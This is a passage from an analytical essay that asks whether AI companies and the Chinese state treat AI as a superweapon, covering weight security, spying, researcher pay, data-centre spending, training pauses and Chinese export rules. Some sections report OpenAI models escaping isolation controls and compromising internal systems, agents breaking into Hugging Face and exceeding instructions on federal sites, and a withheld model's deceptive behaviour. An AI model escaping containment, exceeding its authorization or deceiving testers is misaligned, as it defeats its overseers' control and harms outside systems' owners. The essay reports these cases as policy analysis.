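Under the draft, a company would keep its weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. The buildings would follow government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. The company would have to use encrypted physical media to move large amounts of data between enclaves, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

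The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They would have to start preparing years earlier, because they can't quickly add secure buildings or redesign chips. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, when its model may be worth more for that research than for sale. That is close to the situation in which Aschenbrenner expects a decisive advantage. The acknowledgments credit contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Giving advice takes a company little effort, but people certain that AI is ordinary software would be unlikely to plan for a billion-dollar theft.

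### Where the companies stand

AI companies publish safety policies, which describe their goals and some of their precautions. But they don't publicly state their level on RAND's scale, as a speaker from the task force noted in the talk *Security*.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, and aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers are roughly the ones SL3 covers, except for insiders who already have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) removed these insiders from the standard when it took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard to a new model.

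Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could automate research, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so alone. Under the earlier policy, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that by early 2027 its AI could do the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI, with rapid effects on the global balance of power. The company is targeting July 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time such AI exists, but on these dates the AI could arrive before the hardening is done.

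Anthropic also wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it moved resources from that project to general security hardening. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but the prototypes did not have physical security to match. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Situational Awareness noted that Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own scale in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale instead, and recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations do not show which levels Google has reached. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a program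 to detect disloyal insiders, but gives no RAND level.

Outsiders can't verify most claims about a company's security, because publishing its defenses in full would help thieves. Spending would be easier to compare, but the available figures are limited. Anthropic expected in its 2025 policy that ASL-3 would require about 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. That is a forecast, and it doesn't separate the people guarding weights from those protecting customers' data. To infer from a security budget whether a company's leaders believe AI is a superweapon, an observer would need to know how much of it goes to protecting weights, and whether a bank or cloud company of similar size spends less on its own secrets.

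### Spies, intruders and a hidden recorder

*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, described all the leading American AI companies as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. Some company insiders claimed that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies saw everything it did. Most of the report's interviewees are unnamed.

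The public cases Gladstone cites in support are much less dramatic. Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, and others used a stolen Microsoft key to read customers' data. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files for about a year before the company noticed. The files described Google's AI chips and data centers, not model weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

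Gladstone's claim of penetration is still plausible if it means that China has an informant somewhere in each company. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Commission that Beijing seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. But having an informant is very different from having a copy of the weights, and Gladstone's evidence for stolen weights comes mostly from anonymous sources. The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, because RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

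In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems, and Anthropic confirmed that they had gained limited access (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic said the agents had not reached any model weights or source code, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

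Companies usually guard weights much more closely than sales records, so this intrusion is weak evidence about how well they protect weights. But the agents reached salary records and internal messages, which could help a spy decide whom to bribe or impersonate.

On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot. Nobody has reported stolen weights in either case. A hidden recorder would be more useful for stealing methods and plans discussed in meetings, which are hard to protect with encryption.

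OpenAI's own models caused a more worrying failure that summer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models being tested for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. The models were already running inside OpenAI, so they had some of the advantages of a disloyal employee. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee and give them similar tools.

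### Government protection

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) argues that Washington must treat these companies' security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. The country would suffer most of the harm if model weights were stolen, so companies will probably spend too little on preventing theft.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. They also want agencies to share classified intelligence about threats. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and could profit from these recommendations, as the paper discloses.

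Only the government can grant security clearances or threaten people with prison for leaking national secrets. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal AGI weights, if that were its top priority, even after a complete private crash program to secure them.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but these were for the military and intelligence agencies' own use. Trump's June 2026 memorandum added an instruction to protect frontier models. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California's law also requires large developers to describe how they secure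 unreleased weights, but does not specify how secure those weights must be.

Companies still largely decide for themselves how well to protect their model weights. Officials who believed AI would soon be a superweapon would want to set a minimum level of protection and check that companies met it.

### Disbelief or a race?

The companies' limited security could mean that they don't expect AI to become a superweapon. It could also mean that they do, but fear falling behind if they slow down and their competitors don't. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A company whose security measures slow its research by 10 percent may lose its lead over the others, although the country would benefit if they all accepted the delay.

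A company that was certain AI would be a superweapon might still refuse to be the first to adopt strict security. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and spies have a 60 percent chance of stealing each company's model weights, or 10 percent if the company adopts strict security. If none of them does, the chance that spies steal from at least one is about 94 percent. If just one does, the chance drops only to 86 percent, and that company falls behind its competitors. If all three do, the chance is 27 percent.

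Such a company would probably ask for rules that bind everyone, and some companies do. Anthropic attributes its retreat from unilateral promises to a "collective action problem", and has made other commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. Its proposed law, Anthropic (2026), would count the theft of a large developer's weights as a critical safety incident. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure their systems. These requests do not bind the companies until a law passes, but they are what the race explanation predicts.

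The race doesn't explain why companies would neglect easy precautions. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that the companies did almost no background checks and kept secrets on easily hacked online services. Fixing these problems would hardly have made any company fall behind. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Gladstone that the company's leaders did not care, because nobody would fire them for bad security but they would lose power if they fell behind. He stressed that this was only a guess.

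The race argument is also weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because a spy could not get an equally good model from anyone else. If Anthropic had thought Mythos was a superweapon, its expected lead would have given it a strong reason to protect the model whatever its competitors did.

Disbelief that AI is a superweapon explains ordinary commercial security well, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's prototypes for isolated research as easily. Anthropic may think that only later models will need such protection. Aschenbrenner thought so too in 2024, but he wanted companies to start preparing years before they built AGI.

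Falling short of SL5 is therefore weak evidence about whether a company believes AI is a superweapon. If 80 percent of companies that believe this and 95 percent of those that don't would have fallen short by now, then learning that a company has fallen short lowers the probability that it believes this from 20 percent to about 17 percent. It would be much more informative if a company moved its researchers onto an isolated network and accepted the resulting delay while its competitors carried on as before.

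## Pay for researchers, spending on computing, and pauses in training

AI companies bid for researchers and buy computers as if a great deal depended on getting ahead. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training their best models. A company racing to own a superweapon would do that only for a very good reason.

### The bidding for researchers

Meta set off the best-known round of bidding in mid-2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed developers. In June, Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large, and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. Most figures for individual packages and deals come from anonymous sources.

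| Who | Reported terms | What the parties confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, 2025 | About $250 million from Meta over four years, in cash and shares | He joined Meta |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of a startup, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion from Meta over at least six years | Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous"; he joined later that year |
| Scale AI, 2025 | About $14 billion from Meta for 49 percent of the company | The investment, and Alexandr Wang's move to Meta |
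| Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion from Google | A technology license, and the hiring of the chief executive and some staff |
| Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion from Google | A technology license, and the hiring of both founders and some staff |
| Inflection, 2024 | $650 million from Microsoft | The hiring of two founders and most of the staff |

In each of the four company deals, the buyer hired the leaders without buying the whole business. Much of the money went to earlier investors or paid for technology, so the price divided by the number of people hired doesn't measure what each person was worth.

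The individual figures combine cash with shares that vest, meaning employees receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave. The shares also change in value. Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, and rose 15.9 percent on November 30, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An award worth $100 million at the previous close would have gained nearly $16 million that day.

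More typical pay is far lower. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average pay in shares at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. By late 2026 Anthropic could also offer researchers shares with a public market price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold stock to the public, also describes a class of employee shares that gives holders votes on a few matters but no money.

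Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individual employees, because doing so would be unfair to their colleagues. If he had thought that losing one researcher could decide who got a superweapon, fairness would have been a poor reason not to match an offer. But he may have expected most of his staff to stay anyway.

### What a 1 percent improvement is worth

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and a researcher finds a way to get 1 percent more out of it. The company would otherwise have to spend another $100 million a year to get the same results, so the researcher is worth about $100 million a year.

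This estimate assumes that the improvement applies to the whole budget, that the company would have bought the extra computing, and that nobody else on its staff would have found the same improvement. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the next best candidate would have found a 0.8 percent improvement, hiring the better one is worth only $20 million a year. But a method may stay useful for several years, and a company may also pay to keep a researcher away from its competitors.

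Deitke's reported pay package averages about $62 million a year. On these assumptions, a company could justify that amount without expecting AI to be a superweapon. A company that did expect a superweapon would pay as much or more, so high pay is almost no evidence either way.

The Manhattan Project paid its scientists much less than AI companies pay researchers today. Los Alamos generally paid academics about what they had earned at their universities, and soldiers with technical training worked there on army pay. Many scientists joined out of duty or because they feared a German bomb. A government at war can appeal to patriotism and draft people, while a company in peacetime has to outbid its competitors. Today's salaries therefore depend more on the kind of employer than on what the employer expects to build.

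### Who pays if the data centers fail

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their total may have risen by 80 percent in a year. If computing budgets grew as fast, a researcher who made that computing 1 percent more productive would be worth 80 percent more, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

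Suppose the equipment the companies bought for $740 billion in 2026 lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. To justify the spending, the companies must earn about $195 billion a year from the equipment after running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, they need sales of about $390 billion a year for five years. If they kept buying at this rate, they would eventually need sales of nearly $2 trillion a year.

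That equals about 6 percent of US GDP, although the customers are worldwide and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Only a very important technology could earn that much, but it might be a general-purpose technology rather than a superweapon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. If it grew that fast for another year, its annualized revenue would reach almost $300 billion. Few companies sustain such growth, but investors can expect some of it to continue without believing that AI is a superweapon.

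If the customers don't come, the shareholders of the four big companies will lose first. Anthropic is more exposed. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion on hand, though it raised more when it sold shares in November. If Anthropic couldn't pay, suppliers and lenders who had built data centers for it could bear much of the loss, while its shareholders could lose only what they had put in. People accept worse odds on a bet when they share fully in the gains but only partly in the losses. This is another reason for heavy spending that has nothing to do with weapons.

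Heavy spending by several rival AI companies makes more sense if they expect a market with room for several sellers than if they expect one owner to dominate the rest. In the second case, most of them would lose their investment, and a government would probably take over the winner before it paid a dividend. However, a small chance of an enormous prize could also attract them, so the spending is at most weak evidence against a belief that AI is a superweapon.

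Anthropic's filing also describes a plan closer to the superweapon view. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the claim is stronger evidence than an ordinary public statement. But companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, and Anthropic warned investors about losing business.

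### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays".

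Any company whose product had broken into someone else's computers would have reason to stop and investigate, if only to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seems. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11 and was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that kind of shortage can use some of the computers that a pause leaves idle to serve customers.

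OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public didn't learn of the pause until around September 26. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. If the dates OpenAI later gave are right, the pause began about five days before the public knew about it. Concern for OpenAI's reputation therefore can't easily explain the whole pause, though executives may have expected the news to leak.

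Fear of an accident explains this pause best. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. A company mainly afraid of losing a race to a superweapon would find it hard to accept an open-ended stop. Altman did worry about competitors, since he had told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, as Siddiqui reports. President Trump was less willing to slow down, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot.

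### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Press reports also described deceptive behavior in tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

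Concern for reputation and liability explains more in this case than in the September pause. AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day, and customers would have blamed OpenAI if the model had deceived them or exceeded its instructions. Fear of an accident would also have been enough to explain the decision.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is almost no evidence about a race, because withholding a product reduces sales but doesn't necessarily slow research. OpenAI could still study the model and train its successor, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that thought GPT-6.1 Astra was a superweapon would also have withheld it, but would be very unlikely to have announced what was wrong with it.

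On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also proposed a rule that could slow research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safeguards in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working out the details.

### Anthropic drops a promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

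Anthropic was plainly afraid of falling behind, but not necessarily because it saw AI as a superweapon. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company worried only about its customers would also have wanted to drop the promise to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, but the company evidently thought the change was worth the damage to its reputation.

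The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in one important case, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. It would then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Someone seeking a decisive strategic advantage would use such a lead to get further ahead. But the commitment doesn't constrain Anthropic until it has the lead, and Anthropic decides whether it does.

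### Then Anthropic slows down anyway

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related work.

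Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. On his figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may have contributed. The founders could have ignored most complaints anyway, because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote.

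A company that feared losing a superweapon to China could have a good reason for this delay. Suppose it is nine months ahead and would lose that whole lead if spies stole its new model. If the chance of theft is 30 percent, its expected lead is 6.3 months. A six-week delay would shorten the lead to 7.5 months, but if it also cut the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead would rise to about 6.8 months. A company interested only in profit would have less reason to wait, because it could still sell a model that China had copied.

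But the delay had a second purpose, and fear of an accident would explain both. A stolen model could help terrorists as well as an army. Some people who take superintelligence very seriously wanted a much longer pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of how powerful someone thinks AI will become.

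*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The company gives up little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. But a company seeking only profit would have no reason to keep its best tool from its own staff. Amodei presented the wait as a first step toward preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. That suggests he takes seriously the rapid self-improvement that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on, but mainly fears losing control of it.

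Of the acts discussed here, only the delay to protect model weights helps distinguish belief in a superweapon from the expectation of profit, and it is weak evidence. If leaders who believe AI will be a superweapon were one and a half times as likely to accept the delay as leaders who don't, a 20 percent chance that Anthropic's leaders hold that belief would rise to about 27 percent.

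## What the Chinese state has done

Anthropic's six-week delay would be riskier if the Chinese government were trying to build superintelligence first. American officials and executives often say it is, and give this as a reason not to slow down. The Chinese government publishes a good deal about its goals for AI, although it would not publish a plan for a secret weapon.

### What the central documents ask for

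The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). That August the State Council issued another plan, "AI Plus".

| | 2017 plan | April 2025 session | "AI Plus" |
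|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | A core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | A strong orientation toward practical use | AI agents and devices in over 70 percent use by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030 |
| Self-reliance | Admits that China lags in theory and high-end chips | Better domestic chips and software | More data, computing and talent at home |
| AGI | No target | No target | No target, but support for several lines of research |
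| Safety | Laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025 | New laws and systems for monitoring risk | New laws, security assessments and rules that vary with the risk |

"AI Plus" is the best evidence of the three, because the State Council addressed it to the provincial governments and ministries that have to carry it out. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) describes a push to get AI into virtually every industry between 2025 and 2035, with an emphasis on open-source AI. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, lists the plan's adoption targets in its summary, and they are what Ding's theory would predict from a government that wants to win by diffusion. A follow-up policy for factories calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing and 1,000 companies to serve as examples, according to CSET's *Implementation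 Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

Xi Jinping's language at the Politburo session was more competitive. He spoke of seizing the initiative and gaining the advantage in AI, according to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. He also wanted China to use its system for mobilizing resources nationwide, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Chinese leaders associate that system with the campaigns that built the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite, but they have since applied it to chips and many other technologies. Xi told the same session that AI should be an international public good, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. He probably meant that part for foreign governments, and it didn't require him to give anything up.

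Chinese leaders have paid some attention to AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the phrase may well have meant chatbots. Translating it as "artificial general intelligence" makes the Politburo sound far more ambitious.

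### How much Beijing spends

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it spends on AI, and the estimates count different things. CSET estimated that public spending on AI research and development, including military research, was between $2 billion and $8.4 billion in 2018. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that government venture capital funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that the government would account for up to $56 billion of the country's $84 billion to $98 billion in AI capital spending that year.

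The Bank of America figure includes buildings and equipment, so it should be much larger than an estimate of research spending. It was also a forecast. Chinese governments often announce funds that never raise their full amount, and analysts can count the same money twice if a state fund invests in a company that then builds a data center.

The bank's highest estimate of all Chinese spending is less than a quarter of the $410 billion that the four big American technology companies spent in 2025, though part of the American total has nothing to do with AI. But the Chinese state's portion of China's spending looks large compared with US federal spending on AI. It would be about 0.3 percent of China's GDP, while the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP.

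That comparison overstates the evidence that Beijing believes AI is a superweapon. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that China spends about 4 percent of GDP a year on industrial policy, including support for electric cars, solar panels and shipbuilding. If both figures are roughly right, AI accounts for less than a tenth of what China spends on favored industries. Local officials have also built data centers that stood largely idle for lack of customers, whereas a government rushing to build one superintelligent system would have put those chips in one place.

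Estimates of computing power are similarly incomplete. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the computing capacity in its database of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. But the database covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive. Counting by location also misses the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

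### Passports and a blocked sale

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive for leverage, as China believes happened when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

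These limits have a real drawback, since researchers who cannot travel miss conferences and may prefer to work elsewhere. Still, the limits are only weak evidence of what Beijing thinks of AI, because it restricts travel so readily. A government guarding a superweapon would certainly impose them, but Chinese authorities also collect passports from many teachers and bank employees, and in 2025 they reportedly asked rare earth companies for lists of their technical experts to keep them from taking secrets abroad.

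The Chinese government tried to keep Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving. The founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for more than $2 billion. The Chinese commerce ministry opened a review, authorities reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the sale.

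By blocking Meta's purchase of Manus, Beijing gave up some goodwill among investors, who now know that moving to Singapore may not put a company out of its reach. But it can't have been protecting a superweapon, because Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Meta would have gained talented engineers and a popular product, but no frontier model. It is much more likely that Beijing wanted to stop other startups from following Manus abroad.

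### Refusing Nvidia's chips

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is more informative, because it reduced China's computing power. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. By November, according to Reuters, officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. In 2026 Beijing was also reluctant to allow imports of Nvidia's H200.

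A government that expected AI to become decisive within a few years would have wanted every good chip it could get. Beijing is refusing them and accepting slower AI development now to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers, which makes sense if the contest will last for decades.

Chinese officials may have had other reasons to refuse the H200. They may sincerely fear that Washington could disable American chips or spy through them, and anyone who expected to depend on those chips for a superweapon would fear this most. They may also have known that companies could get by with smuggled and rented chips, in which case refusing the H200 set the companies back less than it seemed. But when Nvidia's chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, Washington had just closed much of the rental market, so it would have been a good time for a government racing to build superintelligence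 to let them in.

### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalog of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, lists 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The public could comment until November 15. Until a final version takes effect, anyone exporting one of these technologies must first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

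Under the draft, companies could not export a banned technology at all and would need a license for a restricted one. Three kinds of AI technology face the tightest limits, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV:

- **Models trained on sensitive data.** The draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data", however small the model.
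- **Agents for sensitive uses.** It would restrict agents above a certain level of performance, and ban those built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.
- **Computing.** It would control technology for designing AI chips and for connecting them in large clusters.

The draft also has numerical thresholds, including more than 2 trillion parameters (or weights), a place among the world's ten most capable models, or more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. A company with 10,000 H200 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need nearly ten months to reach the calculation threshold. The Biden administration used the same threshold in its short-lived export controls on model weights.

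#### What the draft leaves out

The exemptions would let most Chinese AI companies operate as before. MOFCOM excludes any technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish a listed technology for the first time would need a license, but *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that it would get one automatically and almost immediately. The same terms would apply to Chinese companies that build their own computing centers abroad.

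Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The ministry reasons that a technology is exported only when it moves out of China. A customer in Brazil can send questions to a model in Hangzhou and get answers while the weights stay in China. If the developer installed the model on the customer's servers, the weights would leave the country and the export rules would apply.

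That distinction would suit a government worried about theft, since access through an API is much easier to monitor and withdraw. The automatic license for open-source releases would not suit such a government at all, because a ministry that feared giving a rival a superweapon would have stopped those releases first. The solar provisions in the same draft list also fit poorly with the superweapon view. They would ban exports of methods for making a new type of solar panel, presumably to protect China's world lead in solar manufacturing.

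The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. Xie and Huang quote a spokesperson who warned that such tools could harm everyone if "non-state actors" obtained them, and who wanted AI to stay under human control. In the United States, the NSA's secret tests also focus on hacking. The two governments seem to agree that AI's hacking ability is dangerous, but neither has treated AI as a whole that way.

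Trade bargaining could explain the timing. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society, a former American trade negotiator, who thought the draft showed how fragile the truce between the two countries was. Chinese officials called the revision routine, and they do revise the catalog often. But the draft would add 40 technologies at once, a much larger change than the July 2025 revision, which added one, removed three and modified one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

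### Official support for open weights

Chinese companies were publishing strong open models long before the draft, with official approval. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the day the company released its R1 model in January 2025. A month later, Xi seated Liang among the country's leading entrepreneurs. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (which sells its models abroad as Z.ai) have also published large models. If officials had thought these models could give their owner a decisive advantage, they could have stopped the releases, because Chinese companies rarely defy a direct request.

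Companies have their own reasons to release open models. Foreign customers who distrust a Chinese API can run an open model on their own computers, and a developer short of chips doesn't have to serve every user itself. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, attributes the growth of Chinese models to low costs and eager investors. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed so that it can sell access to them, much as Meta does.

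In 2026 officials began looking for ways to control these releases. The commerce ministry reportedly discussed export controls on models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and Trivium China, a research firm, thought the talks could change how Chinese developers release their weights. But Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in a speech at that year's World AI Conference. The October draft kept publication easy, but gave officials a list of what companies wanted to publish and a license they could one day stop granting automatically.

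DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The claim comes from Yuyuan Tantian, which had an interest in finding good examples because it was trying to calm fears that China was closing its doors. A refusal would be much better evidence of a change in policy. If Beijing blocked a Chinese company from publishing its best model because the model was too capable, the superweapon view of Chinese policy would be considerably more credible.

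### Military programs and AGI

The Chinese army wants AI. It predicts "intelligentized" warfare in its doctrine, and the 2017 plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their work. In 2021 CSET examined about 66,000 army procurement records from 2020, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It was buying tools such as drones, software that predicts machine failures, and systems for analyzing intelligence. An army buys such tools when it thinks AI is useful, and the Pentagon was spending a similar amount on similar tools.

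CSET could see only public records, so its estimate leaves out classified purchases. The estimate also predates ChatGPT. The army has since shown interest in DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those, so its interest is weak evidence about whether it has something better of its own.

No public evidence shows a centralized Chinese program to build AGI. The nearest thing is a group of state-supported institutes, including the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu has led since 2020. In 2023 Zhu proposed that China treat AGI as it had once treated the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and its first satellite. Like the American commission that wanted a Manhattan Project, he could recommend such a program but not fund it, and the Chinese government does not appear to have followed his advice.

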